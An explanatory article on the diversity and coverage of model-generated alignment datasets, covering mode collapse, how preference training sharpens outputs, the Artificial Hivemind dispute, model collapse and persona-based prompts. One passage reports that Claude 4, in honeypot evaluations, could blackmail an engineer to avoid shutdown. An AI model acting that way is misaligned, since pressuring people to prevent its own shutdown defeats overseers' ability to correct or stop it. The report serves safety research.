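# Diversity and coverage of model-generated alignment datasets

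## What diversity and coverage mean in model-generated alignment data

Alignment data is training data meant to shape how a language model behaves, including what it helps with, what it refuses, and how it acts when a task gives it room to do harm. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent and well informed but doesn't settle how it behaves, so developers shape its behavior afterwards, mostly in post-training. Early on, people wrote most post-training examples by hand. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* that the cost of good hand annotation is growing rapidly. Developers therefore increasingly use one language model, the generator, to write training data for another, the student. The generator and the student can be the same model.

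Whether the student behaves well outside the typical case depends partly on the diversity and coverage of its training data. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. Coverage is how much of a stated target the dataset reaches, where the target might be the requests real users make, a list of risks, or the clauses of a policy. For example, a thousand prompts about a thousand different hobbies are diverse, but they cover almost none of what a model needs to learn to run a company's email.

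### Kinds of alignment data

Demonstrations are example conversations in which the assistant responds as the developer would like. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student model to imitate them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one such dataset at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In this dataset, users ask the assistant for advice about situations where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

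Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the better response. A developer can train the student on the pairs directly or use them to fit a reward model that scores new responses.

A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment gives the student a task or situation, lets it respond and returns a reward. The developer supplies the situation, the scoring rule and any tools the student may call, such as a search engine. The student generates the responses in its current state, so they are on-policy data.

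Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories. Anthropic's SDF corpus contained more than 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of it discussed the "constitution" in which the company sets out how Claude should think and behave.

Documents are useful alongside demonstrations because different values can explain the same demonstrated behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same chats, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper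 options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. More chats of the same kind could not have established which value lay behind the cheese preferences, since they would have been consistent with both.

Different kinds of data can be narrow in different ways. A preference dataset may have highly varied prompts but pair each one with two responses that hardly differ. An environment may present many situations but reward only one kind of answer.

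### The generation loop

Most pipelines generate data, filter it and train on it, as Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*. The developer picks a seed (an example, a text, a topic or a persona, meaning a short description of a person), builds a prompt around it, samples one or more outputs from the generator, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The survey found that many methods get their diversity simply from using a large number of seeds. Filtering can reduce that diversity, since a strict filter can remove unusual items along with wrong ones.

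*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is the historical starting point. It began with 175 hand-written tasks and showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time to get it to write new ones. It discarded new tasks whose wording overlapped too much with an existing task, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of roughly 52,000 instructions.

Pipelines now have more stages. Anthropic has Claude list about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes and draft several documents for each subtype. A fresh instance of Claude rewrites every draft, and a scoring step removes those that fit the constitution badly. Other teams combine existing datasets. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an SFT set of 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses written by other companies' models, and followed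 it with seven stages of RL. Most of that data teaches mathematics, coding and tool use, and only a small part concerns alignment in the narrow sense. Still, a team that works this way inherits the gaps in the output of models it did not run.

Some pipelines also use training results to decide what data to generate next. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes checking the spread, difficulty and correctness of generated samples, then running a small SFT trial. If the trial gives weak results in a domain, the pipeline treats this as a sign of missing data and generates samples to fill the gap in the next round.

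### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Havrilla and colleagues define a target task as a probability distribution over the space of all possible input-output pairs. Quality measures how correct and free of noise the samples are for that task. Since one can score each sample separately, a dataset's quality is usually the average of its samples' scores. They define diversity without reference to a target task, as how close the dataset comes to a uniform spread over the whole space, so it is a property of the dataset rather than of any one sample. Complexity is the size of a sample under some fixed way of representing it, which in practice stands for how difficult the sample is or how many parts it combines.

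This definition includes coverage in diversity, because a uniform spread over everything reaches everything. For alignment data it helps to separate the two, because developers want a particular region of sentences with particular weights, not a uniform spread over all sentences, which they couldn't produce anyway. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the share of nodes in a taxonomy, a tree of categories, that a dataset reaches. The theory of preference learning uses a different measure, the coverage coefficient, which compares a response's probability under a target policy with its probability under the data distribution.

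Davidson and colleagues illustrate quality, complexity and diversity with pictures of cats. If the request is for a red cat, quality is whether the picture shows a red cat. A picture of a cat half hidden in shadow is more complex. Global diversity is the range of breeds, colours and surroundings in the whole set, while local diversity is the number of different versions of one red cat on one couch. They add that the categories can overlap, since a rare case might count towards diversity or complexity. Usage is even looser elsewhere. *Position* (2024), an analysis of 135 image and text datasets, argues that curators who claim diversity should define it and validate a measure of it, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers often don't make clear which definition they mean.

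Diversity and coverage do come apart in practice. When Davidson and colleagues compared real datasets with generated ones, the real data was sometimes more and sometimes less diverse by embedding distance (an embedding is a vector that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together). On taxonomy coverage the real data almost always came out behind. I̶t̶ 

surely helped the generated data that it came from a taxonomy in the first place, and the comparison assumes, as the paper grants, that the taxonomies map the whole domain.

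A gap in coverage had more serious consequences when Anthropic trained Claude 4. The RL environments for harmlessness varied in topic, but nearly all were chats without tools. The model then behaved badly in honeypot evaluations, test scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, where it worked as an agent with tools and could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the failure largely to this gap. In a later experiment, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) without changing the users' requests, and honeypot scores improved faster. They describe the effect as substantial in their post's introduction and as small but significant in its results section, so its size is unclear.

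Coverage also helps less when the responses are lower in quality. The same team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave in situations very similar to the honeypots, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about ethics. Diverse data can also be low in quality. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 of their varied Self-Instruct items, only 54% were valid in every part.

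More complex questions help only while the generator can still answer them correctly. Davidson and colleagues split generated questions by complexity and trained a small student model on each part. On grade-school mathematics, training on the most complex 40% gave a 10% gain in accuracy over training on the least complex 40%. On law-exam questions, where the generator scored only 57%, more data improved the student only when the questions were simple.

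### What can vary

Topic is the obvious and easiest thing to vary, but the wording can stay monotonous even when the topics differ. In the instructions to its generator, Anthropic complains that many system prompts open with "You are", that users introduce themselves by name, and that their messages are too long and too well organised for real people. Users can also vary in expertise, mood or motive. The task can vary too, since asking for advice about a contract differs from asking the model to sign one. The format can be a plain chat, a chat with tools or a blog post.

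Example length affects which kinds of data the student sees most, so a dataset's balance can look different when measured in tokens rather than samples. In the Rufus-Air mixture, mathematics and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of samples but 49.1% of the tokens that count in training.

Diversity also applies to the responses. Wang and colleagues noticed that when GPT-3 had to invent exercises in spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences. They avoided this by choosing the answer first and having the model write a sentence to match.

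Ten topics, ten kinds of user and ten formats make 1,000 combinations, but ten well-chosen prompts can include every topic, kind of user and format while covering only 1% of the combinations. A dataset reported to have full coverage of each dimension separately could therefore still be missing most combinations.

### Counting types and missing rare ones

Suppose a developer lists ten types of situation in which an assistant should raise a concern before acting, and a generator writes 1,000 prompts. Two types get 400 prompts each, two get 100 each and six get none. Coverage is four types out of ten, or 40%.

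That figure doesn't account for how unevenly the prompts fall among the four types, but the effective number of types does. If p is each type's share of the prompts, the entropy H = −Σ p ln p measures how evenly the shares are spread. Here H = 2(0.4 × 0.916) + 2(0.1 × 2.303) ≈ 1.19. The effective number is e^H, about 3.3, so the dataset is as spread out as one with 3.3 equally common types. Other ways of dividing the same 1,000 prompts show why both numbers are useful.

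| Prompts per type | Coverage | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 400, 100, 100, six with none | 40% | 3.3 |
| 250 each for four types, six with none | 40% | 4.0 |
| 910 for one type, 10 each for the other nine | 100% | 1.6 |
| 100 each for all ten | 100% | 10.0 |

The third dataset covers every type, but most of its examples are of one type. Neither number reflects how much each type matters. If the six missing types make up 2% of real use, the first dataset covers the other 98%, which may be fine for a writing assistant but unacceptable if the missing 2% includes medical emergencies.

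A dataset can miss rare situations even when nothing is wrong with the generator. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the generator's output, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. With a hundred different situations of that rarity, the developer should expect about 37 to be absent. Reducing the chance of missing a single situation to 5% takes about 3,000 draws. That gives a 95% chance of at least one example, but one example may teach the student little. A service with a million conversations a day would encounter a situation that makes up 0.1% of them about a thousand times daily.

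Real generators tend to do worse than this because they concentrate on a few likely outputs when many are valid, a problem called mode collapse. If the generator produces the situation a tenth as often as it really occurs, 1,000 draws miss it about 90% of the time, and 10,000 draws miss it 37% of the time.

Generating more data is therefore an inefficient way to reach rare cases. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) make the broader point in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* that more synthetic data does not necessarily produce a better model. Their method picks examples that help on the target task and add something the existing data lacks. It beat other selection methods in their tests, but their language-model tests covered only mathematics problems.

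A developer who knows that a situation exists can also request it by name and set a quota. The sample budget still limits coverage. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 100 samples spread over 200 combinations of categories can cover at most half of them. Quotas also don't help with situations missing from the list. When a model expands a taxonomy, it may leave out a branch, and every situation under that branch will be missing from the data even though measured coverage stays at 100%.

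## Why generated data clusters around a model's favoured forms

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) illustrates mode collapse with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five return the same joke, in which a coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Requests for alignment data are often just as open-ended. Thousands of good answers exist to "write a situation in which an assistant should raise a concern before acting", and nothing in the request singles out any of them, so the dataset fills with the answers the generator is most likely to produce.

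### How sampling and fine-tuning favor common answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. Developers can adjust the draw with a temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely when it is below 1 and flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. They can also use a top-p setting. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, so the rarest continuations can't appear. Even without these adjustments, a joke with a probability of 30% will turn up about 300 times in 1,000 requests. A person writing 1,000 jokes would notice the repeats, but the model handles each request without seeing its earlier answers.

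This repetition often doesn't mirror human writing, because the generator's probabilities don't match the spread of what people write. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared model-written reviews of 742 books with readers' reviews from Goodreads. For each book, Wu and colleagues averaged how positive the reviews were on a scale from 0 to 1. The readers' averages covered the whole scale, while those of Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85. GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's solutions. Less variety isn't always a loss, since the models' code was more often efficient. Changing the temperature, top-p or prompt was not enough to restore the variety, and Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment training removed it.

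SFT may be one cause. It usually trains the student on a single response to each prompt, which raises that response's probability and lowers the probability of other responses, including good ones. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in bias in either direction, and that fine-tuned models can end up too narrow or too varied depending on the model and the dataset. Preference training has more consistently reduced diversity, and there is a fairly simple mathematical explanation of why it might.

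### Why preference training sharpens the output

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward familiarity as well as usefulness, their labels contain what Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. To model it, they use the probability a pretrained model gives a response as a proxy for its familiarity.

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, the model before preference training. Let u(y) be how useful the response really is. The reward is then

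r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y),

where α measures how strongly raters favor familiar text. Preference training looks for a new distribution q that earns a high reward without moving far from p. It maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and β sets the penalty for moving. To find the best q, define q*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The whole objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. Substituting the reward into it gives

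q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β).

Without the familiarity bonus, the exponent on p would be 1, and any positive α raises it above 1. The last factor is the same for all equally useful responses, so among them training raises the old probabilities to a power and rescales them.

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.3. Rare answers lose the largest share of their probability. One that was 50 times less likely than the favorite becomes 2,500 times less likely.

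A rare answer can still win, but the familiarity bonus means it has to be more useful by a wider margin. In the example, the third answer overtakes the first when its advantage in usefulness exceeds 1.83β, compared with 0.92β without the bonus. The bonus therefore matters most when answers hardly differ in usefulness, as with jokes, stories and, often, invented test situations.

*Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, to test whether α is positive. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the response that a pretrained model found more predictable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference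 in predictability moved from one standard deviation against it to one standard deviation in its favor. However, equally correct responses can differ in other ways that affect helpfulness. A clearly organized response may be both more predictable and more helpful, and this test would count the effect of its clarity as typicality bias.

The estimate is also better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because it comes from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, summed over its tokens. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, a bonus on the sum gives an exponent of 6.7, which would lift the favorite in the example from 50% to 97%. For responses of 100 tokens, a bonus on the average gives an exponent of about 1.06 and leaves the favorite at 51%. Two long responses can differ in probability far more than the answers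 in this example, so an exponent this close to 1 may still matter, but the HelpSteer figures aren't enough to determine how much of real mode collapse comes from raters.

Reward models may add to the clustering even where raters have no preference. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from reward models. The scores tracked the human averages less well when people thought the responses were about equally good. Training on such scores can push a model toward one answer even when people would have been happy with several.

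### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang and colleagues also made the best-known measurement of how repetitive models are. They selected 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots, choosing ones that have no single right answer. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Pairs of responses to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

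Different models also produced similar text, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the responses of all 25 models as forming two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

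Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and twelve topics, then applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings. Jiang and colleagues had judged the clusters from a two-dimensional plot, but in the new data such a plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. The three methods found 22 to 41, 6 to 17, and 4 to 23 clusters per topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also had a language model record what each of the 750 responses about time compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In responses the original team shared from 43 of the models it had tested, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

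The topic of time was also a favorable example for the original claim, because one model's responses were more similar on average for it than for any of the other eleven topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally to using responses to unrelated requests as the baseline. These share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any competent writer's answers to a single request would look similar beside them. A fairer baseline is answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and one about a thief who steals hours. Such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times the fairer baseline, a much smaller difference than the original comparison suggested.

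Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses to each request, picked the 50 most similar and found that they came from about eight models on average. That is between the one model expected if each had a distinct style and the roughly 22 expected if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured how many writers the 50 most similar responses would come from if 25 varied humans had written them.

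The claim of two clusters does not hold up in the reanalysis, and a similarity above 0.8 is no longer evidence that a model can't produce more varied responses. Responses are still concentrated, however. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's responses, close to the original result, although their models were newer. Their correction of the metaphor example also leaves a problem for anyone generating data, because much of the variety beyond the river metaphor came from responses that listed several metaphors, a pattern found in five of the 15 models. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, less than two equal clusters would give. A pipeline that asks for one metaphor at a time would therefore collect mostly river metaphors.

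Neither team measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly reflect a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### How people compare

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compare the similarity of model responses with that of human answers. From OpenAssistant, a collection of chats written by volunteers, they chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most of which had at least three answers from different people. They then sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, while answers from different people averaged 0.657.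 The gap was positive in all 13 languages, and remained so with two other embedding models and with a count of shared four-character sequences.

Comparing one model with several people is not quite fair, because one person asked 50 times would also repeat themselves. Comparing several models with several people avoids this problem. In that comparison, the average similarity between models was 0.750, still 0.093 above the human figure, and the models were more alike than people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones, and length can affect similarity. Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters in the single-model comparison, which barely changed the gap, but they did not repeat this check across models.

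Their figures also suggest that using several generators adds variety, though not as much as a group of people would. Responses from two different models are less similar than two samples from one model (0.750 against 0.857).

The gap was larger when a model translated better into the language. This is only an association, and Basque was the study's only low-resource language, but the result gives no reason to expect better models to be more varied. In Japanese and Basque, the output of some very small models broke down into incoherent text, which would have looked like an improvement in diversity if judged by a similarity score alone.

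Fiction shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Human judges and automatic methods both found the models' stories more similar to each other than the human stories were. A single generated story could pass for a typical human one, so the lack of variety was visible only across the collection. A reviewer who checks generated training examples one at a time could therefore miss a similar lack of variety.

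### Tracing one habit back to the training data

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced the repetition of names and settings in model-written stories to a possible source. The two Cornell researchers sent five versions of the request "write a story" to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and ran each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% a character called Elias, 16.7% a Mara and 13.1% an Elara. At least one of just 11 words, which also include professions such as clockmaker and librarian, appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

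Human fiction doesn't account for this, since "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno chose their 11 words because the models overused them, which guarantees some gap, but that choice alone would hardly produce one this large.

The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The words were rare in the pretraining text, and of 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only about 3,000 contained any of them. The share of stories containing them rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% among the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9% in the RL data. A small share of the training examples may therefore have had a very large effect on what the model writes by default.

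The rise across stages is consistent with the idea that preference training amplifies some forms over others. Which forms it amplifies is harder to explain by typicality bias. "Elara" appears less than once per million words in the pretraining data, so a preference for familiar text doesn't obviously favor the name. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaving gentle tales about lighthouse keepers. They did not test this by training a model without the lighthouse stories, and they could not inspect the training data for the other three companies' models.

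The requests in this study were as bare as possible, whereas pipelines for alignment data usually put a seed in the prompt. Even with a seed, the model's favoured forms can appear in any detail the seed leaves open. If a prompt specifies a hospital and a billing error, for example, the model still has to supply the people, their motives and the way the problem comes to light.

### How rare cases disappear over several generations

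The narrowing described so far can happen when a trained generator writes a dataset just once. Model collapse, despite the similar name, is a different process that happens over repeated rounds, as each model trains on data generated by the one before it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made it widely known with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

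A bell curve can illustrate how this happens. Suppose we fit the curve to some data, draw 200 samples from it, discard the old data, fit a new curve to the samples, and then keep repeating the process. By chance, each sample contains slightly too few or too many extreme values. Each round starts from the last one's error, so the errors don't cancel out, and the spread of the curve drifts toward zero. The typical variance shrinks by only about 0.5% per round, but after 200 rounds it is down to roughly 37% of its original value.

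Rare situations can vanish faster, because a single dataset can miss one entirely by chance, and a model trained only on that dataset would have no example of it to pass on. Real student models lose less because their pretraining already included many rare situations.

Keeping the old data largely prevents the loss of variance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result for the case where each round adds its samples to all earlier data, including the original real data. With 200 samples a round, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its starting value.

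Qiao and colleagues show that filtering can undo this protection. In their model, each round generates extra samples and keeps only those closest to a target point, which represents what the filter selects for. Although the selected samples are added to all the earlier data, as before, the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. After t rounds, the variance is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive number that tends to be larger for stricter filters. If ψ were 0.5 and the variance fell at exactly that rate, it would drop to a tenth of its first-round value by round 100.

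Qiao and colleagues had in mind institutions such as hospitals and banks, which can't share records and so judge generated data against their own patients or customers. A hospital that rarely sees a certain disease may discard realistic examples of it as errors. In their experiments, less diversity was lost when several institutions built a shared reference without exchanging raw data. Their theorem assumes bell-shaped data and a filter with a single ideal point, which a filter for text need not have. For example, a check that only removes factual errors need not pull the data toward one point. A model that scores every conversation against one idea of the perfect response fits the theorem better, and Qiao and colleagues note that their assumption also covers some forms of preference optimization.

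The right approach depends partly on whether a developer generates data once or over many rounds. Keeping real data in the mix protects against collapse over repeated rounds, but it can't add situations missing from both the real data and the generator's output. A team that generates data only once doesn't risk this collapse, but its data may still be repetitive, with a lighthouse in half the stories, for example.

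The two processes can also compound. Suppose a student learns to give the three answers from the earlier example with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and then goes through preference training with the same exponent of 2. Its probabilities become about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If it then generates the next dataset, the answer that began at 20% will appear about twice in every 100 samples.

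## Generating prompts and conversations from personas

One way to reduce a generator's repetition is to put a different persona, such as "a moving company driver", into each prompt and ask for something that person might write or need.

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) applied this method at very large scale with Persona Hub, a collection of personas they built at Tencent's AI lab. They argue that other seeds run out of variety too soon, because new examples modeled on a small set stay close to it, and nobody can list every topic by hand outside a narrow field.

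### How to collect a billion personas

Ge and colleagues started with RedPajama v2, a large public collection of web text. They gave a language model texts from it and asked who would likely read, write, like or dislike them. The model generated the persona of a pediatric nurse from a guideline on giving injections to children. More detailed texts led to more detailed personas.

Some people leave little trace on the web, so the team also asked the model who has a close relationship with each persona. For the nurse, the model suggested a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. The team repeated this expansion six times because of the idea that six links connect any two people.

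Many of the billions of personas were nearly identical. The team removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many words two texts share, and then removed personas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. After a quality filter, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. The 0.9 threshold is lenient, since two personas with a similarity of 0.85 both stay. Ge and colleagues suggest a cutoff such as 0.5 for anyone who needs only a million varied personas.

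None of these steps matches the mix of personas to a real population. The relationship step can add a child or a beggar, but it doesn't determine how many there should be.

### From a persona to a conversation

The simplest prompt gives the generator a persona and asks it to guess what that person might request from an assistant. A more elaborate version first gives examples of real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Each example is paired with a persona that a model inferred from the request. Ge and colleagues say this makes the output more like real users' requests, but they don't measure the improvement. A model can then write the later turns, or two models can each play a persona, though simulating a user for a whole conversation brings further problems.

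In their examples, the moving company driver asks for step-by-step instructions for getting a grand piano out of a third-floor apartment, and a musician asks for an explanation of audio filters. The topics have little in common, but both requests are polite and complete, and both specify what the answer should include. In contrast, one of the WildChat requests is just "Name the actual galaxy inside Hoag's object galaxy".

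Entropy makes it possible to separate the variety that personas add from the variety the generator would produce anyway. If Y is the type of output and P the persona, then

H(Y) = H(Y | P) + I(Y; P).

The first term is the average variety in the outputs for a single persona. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the output depends on the persona. Suppose the outputs for one persona typically have an effective number of 2 types, and I(Y; P) is ln 5. The dataset then has an effective number of 2 × 5 = 10 types. If the output doesn't depend on the persona, the second factor is 1, however many personas there are. For the same reason, adding detail to a persona increases diversity only if the detail changes the output.

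Ge and colleagues tested this dependence with 100 pairs of personas at each of three similarity levels, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They generated a math problem from each persona without random sampling. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less similar than the personas. When the prompt also required the problem to involve finance and probability, the problems became more similar. Requests for alignment data often include such constraints, which reduce the persona's effect on the output.

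The team concluded that Persona Hub can ensure diversity even at a scale of a billion items. The evidence doesn't support this, because a few hundred pairs are too few to show how many near-duplicates would appear among a billion problems. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.07 million persona-based problems. It scored 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. But the team didn't train a comparison model on as many problems written without personas, so the gain may come mostly from the amount of mathematics in the training data.

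### Personas in open post-training

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub. GPT-4o wrote math problems, programming tasks and instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. For the constrained instructions, the team wrote 33 examples by hand and gave the generator one example and one persona at a time. The persona datasets supplied about 285,000 of the 939,344 supervised fine-tuning prompts, or 30%. The team drew its safety and refusal prompts from other sources.

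Removing the persona data from the 8-billion-parameter model's SFT mix lowered its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. This is weak evidence that personas help, because the removed data included examples of the same 25 constraint types that IFEval uses, and the experiment did not test the same tasks written without personas. MATH fell from 31.5 to 30.1, while GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, rose slightly, although the accompanying text describes a drop. The average over 12 benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, and the IFEval loss accounts for all of it.

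Newer collections are larger or take their details from other sources. Ge and colleagues added 370 million expert personas to their public release in February 2025. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a marketing paper, lists two other collections of about a million personas each, Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas-USA and its own PersonaGen-1M. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, with a million selected for release. *Synthia* (2025) infers personas from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky. Persona Hub is still used; *Polypersona* (2025), for example, adapts several thousand of its personas to generate survey responses.

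### One request under three personas

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the best day trips near San Francisco, with a word limit, to illustrate what changes when a persona becomes more detailed.

| Persona | Places suggested | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Napa Valley, Muir Woods, Point Reyes, Santa Cruz, Half Moon Bay, Berkeley and Oakland, Sonoma | A general list of places within two hours |
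| A PR manager | Napa Valley, Muir Woods, Half Moon Bay, Sausalito | A quick escape, also suitable for press material or client outings |
| A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers | Napa Valley, Big Sur, Monterey and Carmel, Sausalito and Muir Woods | Places that would look good in influencers' videos |

The persona changed the intended audience and some of the places, but all three answers listed Napa Valley first, included Muir Woods, and read like a travel brochure. Llama-3.3-70B mistakenly recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles from San Francisco, under all three conditions.

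The detail in a persona can matter more when a prompt leaves the subject open. One prompt asked what the persona would do after aliens gave them the ability to solve any problem on Earth. Given the persona "an academic", the model wrote about climate change, poverty and disease, much as it did without a persona. Given an academic specializing in historical clothing, it wrote about the harm done by fast fashion.

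### Does a more detailed persona add variety?

Kambhatla and colleagues first compared two sets of persona-based instructions, from Persona Hub and Tülu 3, with two human-written sets. The generated instructions were less diverse on all five measures, but the datasets also differ in purpose. A set built around 25 types of constraint will repeat phrases about word counts and paragraphs whatever the persona.

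Their main experiment tested responses, using 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a human-written dataset, and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only its first clause. They then paired every prompt with every persona and generated responses with Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller Llama models, all at a temperature of 1.

Two of the measures use compression, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. One compresses the words and the other compresses the sequence of parts of speech. The remaining measures assess the variety of word sequences, the repetition of long phrases across responses, and similarity in meaning based on a language model's embeddings.

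Longer responses tend to repeat more, so the team also ran a version in which they told the model to stay within the length of the human answer to the same prompt, rounded up to the nearest ten words. The table shows the compression ratio for words, where lower means less repetitive. The human answers had a ratio of 2.51.

| Persona | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama with cutoff | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek with cutoff |
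|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Coarse | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Detailed | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.20 |

Coarse personas gave most or all of the improvement that detailed ones did. For Llama, the length cutoff helped more than either kind of persona. Personas also made Llama repeat more long phrases. With detailed personas, its repetition score rose from 1.89 to 2.50, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.86 to 0.59. Similarity in meaning hardly changed for either model. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity, especially in larger models, but that fine detail adds little. The claim about model size is doubtful, because without the cutoff, the compression ratios of the two small Llama models improved at least as much as the 70-billion-parameter model's.

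Each score in the experiment covers 100 responses to 100 different prompts, with a new persona for each prompt. The prompts alone would produce much of the variety, so the scores don't show how many distinct answers 100 personas would give to one prompt, which is where mode collapse is most visible. The scores also measure wording more than subject matter, so a switch from climate change to fast fashion might barely change them.

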